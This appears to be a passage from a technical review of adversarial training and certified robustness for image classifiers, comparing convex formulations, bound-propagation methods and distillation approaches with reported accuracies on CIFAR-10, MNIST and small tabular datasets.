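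Bai and colleagues mix the output probabilities of an accurate but fragile classifier with those of a robust one, and a third network adjusts the mixture for each image. This works because the robust classifier is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, so its output can determine the prediction on attacked images while the fragile classifier's output determines it on many others. The two classifiers can use different training methods, and only the accurate one needs the large data sets that raise clean accuracy.

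Yi and colleagues instead change which attacked images the network trains on. They treat natural images as lying on a curved surface in the space of all possible images. An attack moves an image partly along this surface and partly away from it. On CIFAR-10, they measured an average angle of 74 degrees between the attack and the surface, so most of the movement was away from it. They argue that training on such unnatural images distorts the decision boundary.

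Their method, TART, estimates the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. The attack moves some images further along this surface than others. In each batch, TART trains on the attacked versions of the half that move furthest and the original versions of the rest. Training takes 1.24 times as long as standard adversarial training. Yi and colleagues report consistently higher clean accuracy without a loss of robustness, which again suggests that part of the loss of accuracy comes from the training method.

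## Convex training problems that include the attack

SIM keeps its problem convex by fixing every hidden value. For a network with one hidden layer, fixing which hidden units are on for which training examples is enough, and the problem can then use the true labels and include an attacker. Bai, Gautam and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training*, turned adversarial training into a convex problem this way. Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024), in *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, did the same for a smoother activation function. Their networks were much harder to fool than networks trained without attacks, and lost at most three points of clean accuracy. But most of the experiments were small, and the attacks were simple.

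From here on, x is an input, as in the FGSM formula, and u holds the incoming weights of one hidden unit.

### One vector of weights per activation pattern

A hidden ReLU with input weights u and outgoing weight α adds α · max(0, u·x) to the score. This equals the linear function αu·x on the training examples where the unit is on, and zero on the others. The unit's activation pattern is the list of examples where it is on. Once we know the pattern, the vector αu determines what the unit adds to the score on every training example.

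Many patterns are impossible. For the three points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), a unit without a bias has only six:

| Example of u | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | on | on | on |
| (2, −1) | on | off | on |
| (1, −2) | on | off | off |
| (−1, 2) | off | on | on |
| (−2, 1) | off | on | off |
| (−1, −1) | off | off | off |

The third point is the sum of the first two, so no unit can be on for only the first two or only the third.

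Pilanci and Ergen give each pattern i two vectors, vᵢ for units with a positive outgoing weight and wᵢ for units with a negative one. One vector of each kind is enough, because two units with the same pattern and the same sign can merge into one. For example k, let θₖ be the sum of vᵢ − wᵢ over all patterns in which that example is on. The training problem is then:

minimise the loss of the scores xₖ·θₖ, plus β times the sum of all ‖vᵢ‖₂ and ‖wᵢ‖₂

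subject to xₖ·vᵢ ≥ 0 if pattern i has example k on, and xₖ·vᵢ ≤ 0 if it has it off (and the same for wᵢ)

The scores and constraints are linear in the unknown vectors, so the problem is convex whenever the loss is.

Ordinary training penalises squares, ½(‖u‖² + α²), while the convex problem penalises lengths. Doubling u and halving α leaves the output unchanged, so the best network balances them to make the squared penalty as small as possible. This happens when ‖u‖ = |α|, and the squared penalty then equals the length of αu. The length penalty sets whole vectors to zero, like the penalty that SPR puts on small filters. For n examples, there is an optimal solution with at most n + 1 non-zero vectors.

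Each of these vectors becomes one hidden unit. For that unit, u is the vector divided by the square root of its length, and α is the same square root, with a minus sign if the vector is wᵢ.

Suppose the targets for the three points are 1, 1 and 0. No linear function without a constant term fits them, since its value at the third point would be 2. Two units together do fit them. The first is off at the second point and has the vector (1, −1), which gives 1 at the first point and 0 at the third. The second has the vector (−1, 1) and does the same with the first two points swapped. Each vector has a length of 1.41, and their total of 2.83 is the lowest penalty of any exact fit (calculated for this example). The first unit has incoming weights (0.84, −0.84) and an outgoing weight of 1.19.

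### Sampling the patterns

Ergen and Pilanci (2023), in *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks*, give an upper limit on the number of patterns for n examples of rank r:

P ≤ 2 · [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, r−1)]

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For three points in the plane the limit is 6, which matches the table. For 1,000 examples of rank 10 it is about 5 × 10²¹, too many patterns for any computer to list. The limit grows much more slowly for convolutional networks, where the rank is at most the size of one filter.

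Bai and colleagues sample a pattern by drawing a random direction and recording which training examples have a positive dot product with it. After collecting enough different patterns, they solve the convex problem using only those.

In their 2022 follow-up, Bai and colleagues prove that with enough patterns, adding another random one probably won't lower the loss. Their formula implies that for 600 examples, about 12,000 patterns are enough to be 90% confident that another would lower the loss at most 10% of the time. The theorem doesn't directly limit the distance to the true optimum, and it doesn't apply when there are fewer patterns than examples. Their main image experiment used 36 patterns for 600 images, so only empirical results support using so few.

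One piece of evidence is an experiment on 40 random points in the plane, repeated 15 times, in which the loss hardly improved beyond 128 patterns. Bai and colleagues compare this number with an upper limit of 11,239, but the tighter formula above gives only 80 patterns for such points, or 1,562 if the network has a bias. Sampling therefore saved much less than their comparison suggests.

Ordinary training has a similar limitation. Ergen and Pilanci prove that if gradient descent on a network with m hidden units comes to rest, it does so at a global optimum of the convex problem restricted to m patterns. Both methods thus find the best weights for a limited set of patterns, but they select that set differently.

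A lower training loss does not guarantee better predictions. Bai and colleagues trained networks to tell handwritten 2s from 8s using 24 patterns and a squared loss. A general-purpose solver reached a loss of 1.1 but classified only 71.0% of the test images correctly. Their faster algorithm, stopped after ten iterations at a loss of 223, classified 98.9% correctly, the same as gradient descent. With a different loss function, the general-purpose solver reached 98.2%.

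They also used Fashion-MNIST, but only to separate pullovers from bags, and without an attack. The convex method scored 98.5% in 424 seconds of computing time, and gradient descent scored 98.4% in 74 seconds.

### Adding the attacker

Bai and colleagues start from the hinge loss for two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. It is zero when the margin (the score times the label) is at least 1, and otherwise grows as the margin falls:

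loss of example k = max(0, 1 − yₖ xₖ·θₖ)

As long as no hidden unit switches, the score is a weighted sum of the pixels with weights θₖ. By the duality between per-pixel budgets and the l1 norm, an attacker can lower the margin by exactly ε‖θₖ‖₁:

worst loss of example k = max(0, 1 − yₖ xₖ·θₖ + ε‖θₖ‖₁)

The result is convex, as it is for a linear model. The only difference is that each example has its own weights, built from the units that are active for it. If the attack is bounded in another norm, that norm's dual replaces the l1 norm. With squared error, the same step gives a worst-case absolute error of |e| + ε‖θₖ‖₁ before squaring, as in adversarial regression.

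The formula fails if the attack switches a unit on or off. An attack could then look harmless in the convex problem but do real damage to the network. Bai and colleagues rule this out with stricter constraints:

xₖ·vᵢ ≥ ε‖vᵢ‖₁ if pattern i has example k on, and xₖ·vᵢ ≤ −ε‖vᵢ‖₁ if it has it off

The same holds for wᵢ. Each unit must now keep its state everywhere in the box of permitted changes around each training example.

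The three-point example breaks this rule for any positive ε, because (1, 1)·(1, −1) = 0 puts both units at their switching point at the third point. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can move that point to (1.1, 0.9) and raise the output from 0 to 0.2. Replacing the vectors with (1, −1.25) and (−1.25, 1) lowers both products at the third point to −0.25, below the required maximum of −0.225, so both units stay off throughout the box. The new network still fits all three targets, but the total length rises from 2.83 to 3.20, and the attacker can now move the output at each of the first two points by 0.225 instead of 0.2.

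### Exact on the training data, conservative overall

For a network that satisfies the constraints, the objective includes its exact worst-case loss on the training examples. Bai and colleagues checked this on a small two-dimensional example by plotting the convex formula and the network's true loss around one training point. The two agreed for perturbations within the budget of 0.08 and diverged for larger ones.

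The formulation is conservative only because its constraints exclude any network in which a unit switches on or off inside a perturbation box, even if that network would be the most robust. Its minimum is therefore an upper bound on the minimum of ordinary adversarial training, and the gap disappears as ε approaches zero.

In an extreme case, the constraints can force every weight in the network to be zero (this example is not in either paper). Suppose the network has no bias and one training image is completely black. Every product xₖ·vᵢ for that image is zero, so the constraint becomes 0 ≥ ε‖vᵢ‖₁, which holds only if all the weights are zero. A bias avoids this, but every unit's switching boundary still has to pass between all the boxes, which gets harder with more examples and larger budgets.

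The attack also creates new activation patterns, because a neuron can be active on a perturbed example but inactive on the original. The full problem has to include these too, up to 2ⁿ patterns. The practical algorithm finds some of them by adding random perturbations of size ε to the data while it samples patterns.

The exact worst-case loss applies to the training examples only. For new images, Bai and colleagues relied on attacks, as Tsai and colleagues did.

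### Tests against FGSM and PGD training

The main experiment separated birds from ships in 600 CIFAR-10 images, reduced to 147 values each. The budget was ε = 10, on a scale that the papers do not state. If it refers to grey levels out of 255, it equals 0.039. Bai and colleagues compared the convex methods with gradient descent, averaging seven runs and using 40 steps for PGD:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
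|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, no attack | 79.6% | 47.1% | 45.6% |
| Gradient descent on FGSM examples | 75.3% | 61.0% | 61.0% |
| Gradient descent on PGD examples | 76.6% | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Convex, no attack | 81.0% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Convex, attack in the objective | 78.4% | 67.0% | 66.8% |

Convex training without an attack produced the network that was most accurate on clean images and by far the easiest to fool. Adding the attack to the objective lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points and raised accuracy under PGD by 66 points. In this experiment, the robustness came entirely from the attack term, not from solving a convex problem.

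Convex adversarial training was also more accurate than training by gradient descent on PGD examples, by 1.8 points on clean images and 4.4 under PGD. The standard deviations under PGD were at most half a point for these two methods, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the 4.4-point lead. The convex method reached a lower training objective, 0.65 compared with 0.82, even though it minimises an upper bound, so gradient descent had stopped well short of the best network.

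In the 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues also tested two methods that put a convex bound on the attack but still train by non-convex optimization. The method with a linear bound reached 74.1% clean accuracy and 58.7% under PGD attack, and the method with a semidefinite bound reached 73.4% and 40.5%. Bai and colleagues ran these competing methods themselves, on one small task, so the comparison is not strong evidence against such bounds in general.

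An accuracy of 66.8% is also modest for two classes, since a classifier that always answers "ship" gets 50% under any attack if birds and ships are equally common. Neither paper reports results under AutoAttack or PGD with random restarts. However, FGSM and PGD gave almost the same result for the convex adversarial network, as one would expect if few units switch within the budget.

A second experiment used the Mammographic Masses data, with five measurements for each of 581 training cases. The budget was 0.12 after Bai and colleagues had scaled each measurement to a standard deviation of 1. The figures are averages over 20 runs:

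| Training | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD | Objective | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, no attack | 81.1% | 57.8% | 52.8% | 0.41 | 5 |
| Gradient descent on PGD examples | 81.4% | 75.8% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 143 |
| Convex, no attack | 79.8% | 43.4% | 31.1% | 0.24 | 37 |
| Convex, attack in the objective | 80.0% | 75.7% | 75.7% | 0.97 | 38 |

Here the convex method was only 1.7 points more accurate than PGD training under PGD attack and 1.4 points less accurate on clean data, though it was nearly four times as fast. Its objective of 0.97 is only slightly below 1, the hinge loss of a network that always outputs zero. The constraints seem to have restricted the weights severely. The network still classified well because the predicted class depends only on the sign of the score, not its size.

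With a much smaller budget of 0.005, adding the attack raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 83.0%. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the l1 term in the objective, which reduces overfitting. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar gain from adversarial training when examples were scarce.

### An exact version for polynomial activations

Kuelbs and colleagues avoid switching altogether by replacing the ReLU with a parabola that approximates it:

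σ(t) = 0.09t² + 0.5t + 0.47

A network with one hidden layer of such units is a quadratic function of its input. Its output depends on the hidden units only through three totals: the sum of αuuᵀ (a matrix), the sum of αu (a vector) and the sum of α (a number). The convex problem optimises these totals directly, storing them in two matrices, Z for units with positive outgoing weights and Z′ for units with negative ones. Both must be positive semidefinite, which for Z means that qᵀZq is nonnegative for every vector q. Problems with this kind of constraint are called semidefinite programs, and they are convex.

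The attacker may change the input by any δ with an l2 norm of at most r. Let f(x) be the network's score, and suppose we want to show that the margin y·f(x + δ) never falls below some number s. It is enough to find a λ ≥ 0 such that, for every δ, however large:

y·f(x + δ) − s + λ(‖δ‖₂² − r²) ≥ 0

Within the budget, the term with λ is zero or negative, so the margin must be at least s. For example, suppose the margin is 2 − δ² for a single input and r = 1. The lowest margin within the budget is 1, at δ = 1 and δ = −1. With s = 1 and λ = 1, the left-hand side is zero for every δ, which proves that the margin is at least 1 within the budget.

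The S-procedure, a classical result, guarantees that such a λ exists whenever the bound s holds, even if the quadratic function is not convex. The condition requires one more matrix, linear in the unknowns, to be positive semidefinite. The attacker's search therefore becomes one convex constraint per training example.

Kuelbs and colleagues prove that this semidefinite program has the same optimal value as the original adversarial training problem if the network has at least as many hidden units as the sum of the ranks of Z and Z′ at the solution. This sum is at most 2(d + 1) for d inputs, or 1,570 for a Fashion-MNIST image. The theorem also requires hidden weight vectors of length 1 and a penalty on the absolute values of the outgoing weights.

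The result depends on the l2 budget because the S-procedure used here handles only one quadratic condition on δ, and a per-pixel budget sets one for each pixel. The program also grows quickly. For Fashion-MNIST, Z and Z′ would each have about 308,000 separate entries, and each training image would add a constraint on a 785 × 785 matrix (arithmetic).

Another advantage of quadratic networks is that a similar program computes the exact l2 distance from any input to the decision boundary. Kuelbs and colleagues plot only the average distance over correctly classified test examples, but the individual distances would also give the certified accuracy at every l2 budget.

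### Tests of polynomial networks

Kuelbs and colleagues solved the program exactly on two small data sets. One contains measurements of breast tumours and the other contains radar signals from the ionosphere. They trained with l2 budgets of 1.5 and 1.45 but tested with FGSM, which changes each measurement by up to the attack size. Both networks in each comparison come from convex training:

| Data | Attack size | Attack in the objective | No attack in the objective |
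|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | None (clean) | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Breast cancer | 0.5 | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| Breast cancer | 0.7 | 82.1% | 44.3% |
| Breast cancer | 0.9 | 76.4% | 15.0% |
| Ionosphere | None (clean) | 80.3% | 83.1% |
| Ionosphere | 0.05 | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| Ionosphere | 0.15 | 73.2% | 62.0% |
| Ionosphere | 0.25 | 64.8% | 52.1% |

The breast-cancer network gained 61 points at the largest attack size with no loss of clean accuracy. Attack size is the change to each measurement, whereas the training budget is an l2 norm of 1.5. The data set has nine measurements, so changing each by 0.5 gives an l2 norm of 0.5 × √9 = 1.5, exactly the training budget. The two networks did equally well at that size, and the whole advantage appeared under attacks larger than those in the training objective. The ionosphere data have 34 measurements, and the largest attack there has an l2 norm of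 about 1.46, so all the ionosphere attacks were essentially within the training budget.

All the breast-cancer accuracies are multiples of 1/140 and all the ionosphere ones are multiples of 1/71, so the test sets seem to have had only 140 and 71 examples. If so, the 2.8-point loss of clean accuracy on the ionosphere data amounts to two examples. These test sets would be about 20% of each data set, although Kuelbs and colleagues say they used 10% for testing and another 10% for choosing settings. If they combined the two parts, the accuracies may be slightly optimistic.

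About 64% of the ionosphere signals belong to the larger class, so always predicting that class would do as well as the robust network at the largest attack size. Kuelbs and colleagues found that too large a training budget makes a network predict only the more common class. On the breast-cancer data, this happened above a budget of 2.3, while robustness improved up to a budget of about 1.5.

### Retraining the last layers of a deep network

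For CIFAR-10, Kuelbs and colleagues took an 18-layer network that had been trained in the ordinary way and replaced its last two layers with a robust two-layer network. They trained the new layers on either 1% of the training images or all of them. They turned the constraints into penalties in the objective so that standard software could solve the problem approximately. For comparison, they trained a full network with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for finding weights where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

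| Network | Images for the robust layers | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | | 94.0% | 58.8% | 38.6% | 24.6% | 17.0% |
| Sharpness-aware | | 92.8% | 73.2% | 52.0% | 27.6% | 16.9% |
| Robust polynomial layers | 1% | 93.4% | 70.4% | 55.8% | 41.7% | 30.8% |
| Robust ReLU layers | 1% | 93.5% | 58.5% | 38.9% | 24.4% | 16.8% |
| Robust ReLU layers | All | 92.0% | 81.3% | 67.6% | 52.2% | 40.1% |

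With all the images, the ReLU layers raised accuracy at 8/255 by 23 points and lowered clean accuracy by two points. With 1% of the images, the ReLU layers did not help, while the polynomial layers still helped considerably. Kuelbs and colleagues explain that a quadratic function is less flexible and therefore overfits less.

There are good reasons to doubt the robust accuracies. Kuelbs and colleagues do not name the attack they used on CIFAR-10, and it was probably weak. It left the ordinary network with 17.0% accuracy at 8/255, whereas Yang and colleagues (2020) measured zero robust accuracy for ordinary training at about the same budget. The hinge loss may have weakened the attack further for the robust layers. Its gradient is zero for any image with a margin above 1, so a simple gradient attack on that loss would leave the image unchanged. Bai and colleagues corrected for this by giving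 the flat part of the loss a tiny slope, but Kuelbs and colleagues do not mention a correction.

The budget inside the training problem limits changes to the features that enter the last two layers, not changes to the pixels. The budget was 40 in l1 norm for the ReLU layers and 0.5 in l2 norm for the polynomial layers. The earlier layers stayed fixed, and nothing in the problem limits how far a small pixel change can move their output. The gain at 8/255 is an experimental result that the convex theory does not guarantee. A comparison with PGD training of the whole network would show how useful the gain is, but the paper does not include one.

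### Comparison with SIM

| | SIM | Bai and colleagues | Kuelbs and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | None, copies the baseline's scores | True labels | True labels |
| Attack in the objective | None | Per-pixel or another norm | l2 |
| Depth | Any number of layers, from a trained baseline | One hidden layer | One hidden layer |
| Guarantee | Best weights for the matching problem, none against attacks | Exact worst-case loss on training examples, for an upper-bound problem | Same optimum as adversarial training |

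The guarantees in the last two columns apply to the exact problems. Sampling patterns, or replacing constraints with penalties, weakens them.

SIM's advantage is that it can refit a network with several hidden layers, because the baseline has already determined what those layers compute. The other two methods learn the hidden layer themselves, which limits them to one. The 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues extends the formulas to convolutional networks with two or three layers but does not test this extension.

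Kuelbs and colleagues suggest training deeper networks one layer at a time, with a convex problem for each layer. Every layer after the first then needs a budget for changes in its own inputs. As in their CIFAR-10 experiment, that budget protects against pixel attacks only if one can bound how much the earlier layers amplify changes to the pixels.

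## Convex bounds on the attacker and certified training

Certified training bounds how far a change to the pixels can spread through a deep network. At each layer, it computes a larger convex set containing every value an attacker can produce, and it trains the network to answer correctly even at the worst point of the last set. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) notes that the loss need not be convex in the weights. The bound is still valid for whatever weights training finds, and anyone can compute it for new images.

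### One ReLU between −1 and 2

Suppose an attacker can move the weighted sum v that enters a ReLU anywhere between −1 and 2. Interval bound propagation (IBP) records only that the output h then lies between 0 and 2. The triangle relaxation also records how h depends on v:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ v, h ≤ 2(v + 1)/3

The last condition keeps the output on or below the straight line between the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (−1, 0) and (2, 2). The three conditions describe a triangle, which is the smallest convex set that contains the graph. Wong and Kolter's *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* builds its convex region from such triangles.

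Finding the worst point over all the triangles in a network requires solving a linear program, so faster methods use a single lower line for each triangle. Wong and Kolter's fast bound uses a line parallel to the upper one. The later CROWN method uses either h ≥ 0 or h ≥ v, whichever leaves the smaller area. The table compares the four relaxations on an invented output, h − v/2, whose true range is 0 to 1.

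| Relaxation | Limits on h | Area | Range for h − v/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0 ≤ h ≤ 2 | 6 | −1 to 2.5 |
| Triangle | h ≥ 0, h ≥ v, h ≤ 2(v + 1)/3 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Parallel lines | 2v/3 ≤ h ≤ 2(v + 1)/3 | 2 | −0.17 to 1 |
| CROWN | v ≤ h ≤ 2(v + 1)/3 | 1.5 | −0.5 to 1 |

The interval bound is loose because it combines h = 0 with v = 2, which cannot occur together. CROWN's relaxation has a smaller area than the parallel lines but gives a worse bound here, so area is only a rough guide to how tight a bound will be.

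### From one layer to many

IBP needs only two numbers per unit. A weighted sum multiplies the half-widths of the incoming intervals by the absolute weights, and the ReLU then clips the resulting interval at zero. Because of this clipping, the IBP bound is never looser than the sensitivity matrix bound on a layered network.

The bounds from interval bound propagation (IBP) loosen quickly with depth. Suppose that every layer computes the sum and the difference of two values, plus constants large enough to keep both ReLUs on. Two such layers turn x₁ and x₂ into 2x₁ and 2x₂, apart from the constants. If each input can change by 1, each output can change by 2, but IBP gives 4 because it treats the sum and the difference as independent, although both depend on the same inputs. After ten layers, the true change is at most 32, while IBP gives 1,024. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) also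 describes the error of IBP as growing exponentially with depth.

Linear relaxations avoid this error by expressing each bound in terms of the previous layer and substituting backwards until only the pixels remain. They lose precision only at ReLUs that an attack might switch on or off, so they would be exact in the ten-layer example.

Raghunathan and co-authors proposed a semidefinite bound that also constrains products of hidden values, so it captures some of the dependence between units. Jovanović and colleagues point out that this bound is limited to smaller networks, whereas linear relaxations can certify a 34-layer network. Networks from the semidefinite work are still used as test cases. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) includes one with a single hidden layer of 500 units, trained with a semidefinite penalty.

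A verifier, the program that attempts the proof after training, can tighten any of these bounds by splitting the problem into cases. If it splits the input interval [−1, 2] at zero, the ReLU is linear on each half and the bound becomes exact. But k uncertain units can require 2ᵏ cases, so researchers set a time limit, often 1,000 seconds per image.

### Why tighter bounds trained worse networks

Certified training computes the loss from the lowest margin that the bound allows between the correct class and each other class, so the loss is never below the true worst-case loss. PGD training can underestimate the worst-case loss, because the attack it finds may not be the strongest one.

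Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter relaxations usually train worse networks, even though they come closer to the true worst case. They measured tightness by applying each bound to the same ordinarily trained MNIST network and taking the area under the curve of certified accuracy against budget. The last three columns of the table give certified accuracy after training with each bound, at a budget of 0.3 (about 76 grey levels).

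| Bound | Tightness | Continuous loss | Highly sensitive to weights | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, dense network | Fashion-MNIST, convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | No | 86.8% | 40.4% | 52.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | No | 83.7% | 39.6% | 47.1% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | No | Yes | 75.4% | 41.1% | 40.0% |
| Parallel lines | 3.00 | Yes | Yes | 69.8% | 35.0% | 34.0% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | Yes | 70.2% | 30.2% | 31.5% |

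hBox treats weighted sums exactly but uses intervals for uncertain ReLUs. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN for the output. The MNIST network is convolutional. Of these networks, the dense Fashion-MNIST network is the most similar to SIM's baseline. IBP training gave it a certified accuracy of 40.4% at 38 times the larger budget in the SIM experiment.

Jovanović and colleagues prove that with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter bound would never give lower certified accuracy. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, yet it gave lower certified accuracy on all three networks, so the problem must lie in the optimisation. They attribute this to two properties of the loss, shown in the third and fourth columns.

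The first is continuity. Take the network ReLU(x + w) + 1, with an input x between −1 and 1 and one trainable number w. Its lowest output is 1 for every w from −1 to 1, and IBP finds this value. CROWN also gives 1 while w is at most 0. When w passes 0, CROWN switches to its other lower line and the bound drops to 0, then rises back to 1 as w increases to 1. The gradient on one side of the jump doesn't reflect the bound on the other side, so gradient descent can step across the jump into a worse region and stay there.

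Sensitivity describes how the bound varies with the weights. The slope of the upper line, 2/3 in the example above, is a ratio of numbers that depend on the weights. Each layer combines many such ratios, so the final bound is a ratio of high-degree polynomials. With two hidden layers and ten units in every layer, the formula of Jovanović and colleagues puts the degree at up to 600 in the first layer's weights. Such functions can have many poor local optima. For IBP the degree is 1, so the bound is piecewise linear in those weights.

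This explanation fits the table but does not predict the exact order, because nobody has measured how much each property matters. Jovanović and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with other starting weights, learning rates and optimisers, and reached the same conclusions. They also modified the relaxations to repair one property at a time, but this often damaged another property, and no modified relaxation outperformed IBP.

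### Smoothing the loss and shrinking the box

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) keeps the tight bounds but averages the loss over small random changes to the weights. In the one-number network above, averaging turns the jump at w = 0 into a slope that gradient descent can follow. The noise must be large enough to remove the bad local optima but small enough not to flatten the good ones.

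In the opening comparison, IBP had a certified accuracy of 91.2% with ordinary gradients, and DeepPoly, which is mathematically the same as CROWN, had 90.0%. With smoothing, DeepPoly rose to 91.9% and IBP fell to 90.5%. Smoothing reversed the order, as the theory suggests, but smoothed DeepPoly was only 0.7 points better than IBP without smoothing.

Most other recent methods keep IBP and make it less strict by mixing in attacks. Mao and colleagues describe three:

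- SABR runs PGD first and then propagates a small box around the attacked image. With a budget of 2/255 and a ratio of 0.1, for example, the box allows changes of only 0.2/255.
- TAPS uses IBP for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest, so that an overestimate and an underestimate partly cancel.
- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the PGD loss and the IBP loss.

These losses can fall below the true worst case, so they guarantee nothing during training. The guarantee comes from the verifier afterwards.

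Mao and colleagues add an l1 penalty to reduce overfitting, and increase it until training and validation accuracy roughly match. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, also include one because it has helped certified training before. Neither group relies on the penalty for the certificate, whereas Tsai and colleagues in effect did when they argued that it guarantees robustness.

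### Copying a robust teacher

Two methods from 2026 resemble SIM because they train a new network, the student, to imitate a trained one, the teacher. The teacher has had adversarial training and has the same architecture as the student.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trains a student network to match a teacher's hidden values. Its method, CC-Dist, penalises the squared distance between the teacher's last hidden layer on the original image and the student's on an attacked one, and also uses the student's interval bounds. This is close to state matching for one layer, with the attacker included. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) matches outputs instead. Its method, AD-CERT, trains the student so that its class probabilities on the attacked image match the teacher's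 on the original, and uses an IBP loss with the true labels to make the student certifiable.

Melis and colleagues also tested imitation alone, without the IBP loss. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Clean, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 88.7% | 72.4% | 79.0% | 42.5% |
| Student matched on original images | 89.9% | 30.7% | 81.3% | 0.5% |
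| Student matched on attacked images | 88.6% | 73.6% | 77.1% | 41.6% |

A student trained to copy the robust teacher's outputs on unaltered images kept the clean accuracy but lost most of the robustness. SIM also matches its baseline only on unaltered images, so using it to refit a robust baseline might not produce a robust model either. The comparison is not exact, because SIM also matches every hidden layer and chooses its weights with a convex solver.

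### What certification costs on CIFAR-10

Mao and colleagues retrained the main methods in one code library, using the same seven-layer convolutional network and carefully tuned settings. With ordinary training, that network has a clean accuracy of 91.3%. The table also includes the two 2026 methods, which use the same architecture, and SortNet, a special design discussed below. The CC-Dist figures are averages of six runs.

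| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.7% | about 0% | 78.7% | about 0% |
| IBP | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| CC-Dist | 81.6% | 64.4% | 55.2% | 35.1% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |

At 2/255, AD-CERT loses 12.1 points of clean accuracy compared with ordinary training and 9.5 compared with PGD training. CC-Dist loses 9.7 and 7.1 points, but its certified accuracy is slightly lower. At 8/255, AD-CERT loses far more clean accuracy, 37.6 points compared with ordinary training and 25.0 compared with PGD training, and the resulting network misclassifies nearly half of the unaltered images.

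The zeros for PGD training mean that the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds. The same network classified 72.4% of images correctly under AutoAttack at 2/255, so its accuracy under the best possible attack could be anywhere between 0% and 72.4%. For AD-CERT, the corresponding limits are 65.1% and 68.4%. Certified training therefore removed nearly all of the uncertainty, but it lowered accuracy under attack by about four points and also lowered clean accuracy.

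SortNet leads at 8/255 because its structure makes it 1-Lipschitz, meaning that no score can change by more than the largest change in any pixel. A gap of more than 2ε between the top two scores is therefore enough to certify the prediction. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this perturbation size.

Small differences in the table are weak evidence that one method is better than another. The 95% confidence interval for CC-Dist at 8/255 is ±0.5 points, wider than most of the gaps between the ReLU methods. Kaulen and colleagues also object to comparing methods at a single setting, because each method can be tuned to trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. They searched 300 settings per method on each benchmark and compared the resulting curves. At 2/255, SABR improved from 77.9% clean and 63.6% certified accuracy in the earlier benchmark to 82.0% and 64.1%.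 At 8/255, retuned IBP, the oldest method, reached 51.0% and 35.4%, almost level with the newest ReLU methods. They conclude that progress at this budget has stalled.

These figures are probably all somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose settings by their results on the test images. At 2/255, every method's curve got worse when Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate validation images instead.

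### Bounds for implicit models

Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2022) applied both kinds of bound to implicit models in *Robust Training and Verification of Implicit Neural Networks*. Their models have the same form as SIM's, except that they add bias terms and leave out D, the direct path from input to output. This is the closest test of what SIM could have certified.

Their condition for a unique state is weaker than SIM's limit on row sums. In its simplest form, it replaces the absolute row sum of A with

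μ(A) = the largest value over all rows i of Aii + (the sum of |Aij| over the other entries in the row)

and requires μ(A) < 1. The diagonal entry keeps its sign, so a unit may inhibit itself strongly. The one-state model with a = −3 and b = 1 in the first section breaks SIM's rule but satisfies this one. Simple iteration failed on that model, but Jafarpour and colleagues average each new guess with the old one. With a weight of 1/4 on the new guess, the iteration starting at 0 reaches the solution, 0.25, in one step.

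Their first bound is a Lipschitz constant, a number that limits how far any score can move per unit of change in the pixels:

largest change in any score ≤ ε‖B‖‖C‖/(1 − μ⁺)

Here μ⁺ is μ(A) if that is positive and zero otherwise. The general version gives each state its own scale, which adds another factor. The new bound is the looser bound of El Ghaoui and colleagues with μ⁺ in place of the row-sum limit. For the earlier one-state model with a = −0.5, it gives 2.1 once the direct path is added, compared with 4.1 from the sensitivity matrix and a true figure of about 1.43. Jafarpour and colleagues kept μ(A) at or below zero in their experiments, so loops could not enlarge the bound, whereas SIM's limit allows loops to enlarge it by a factor of up to 100.

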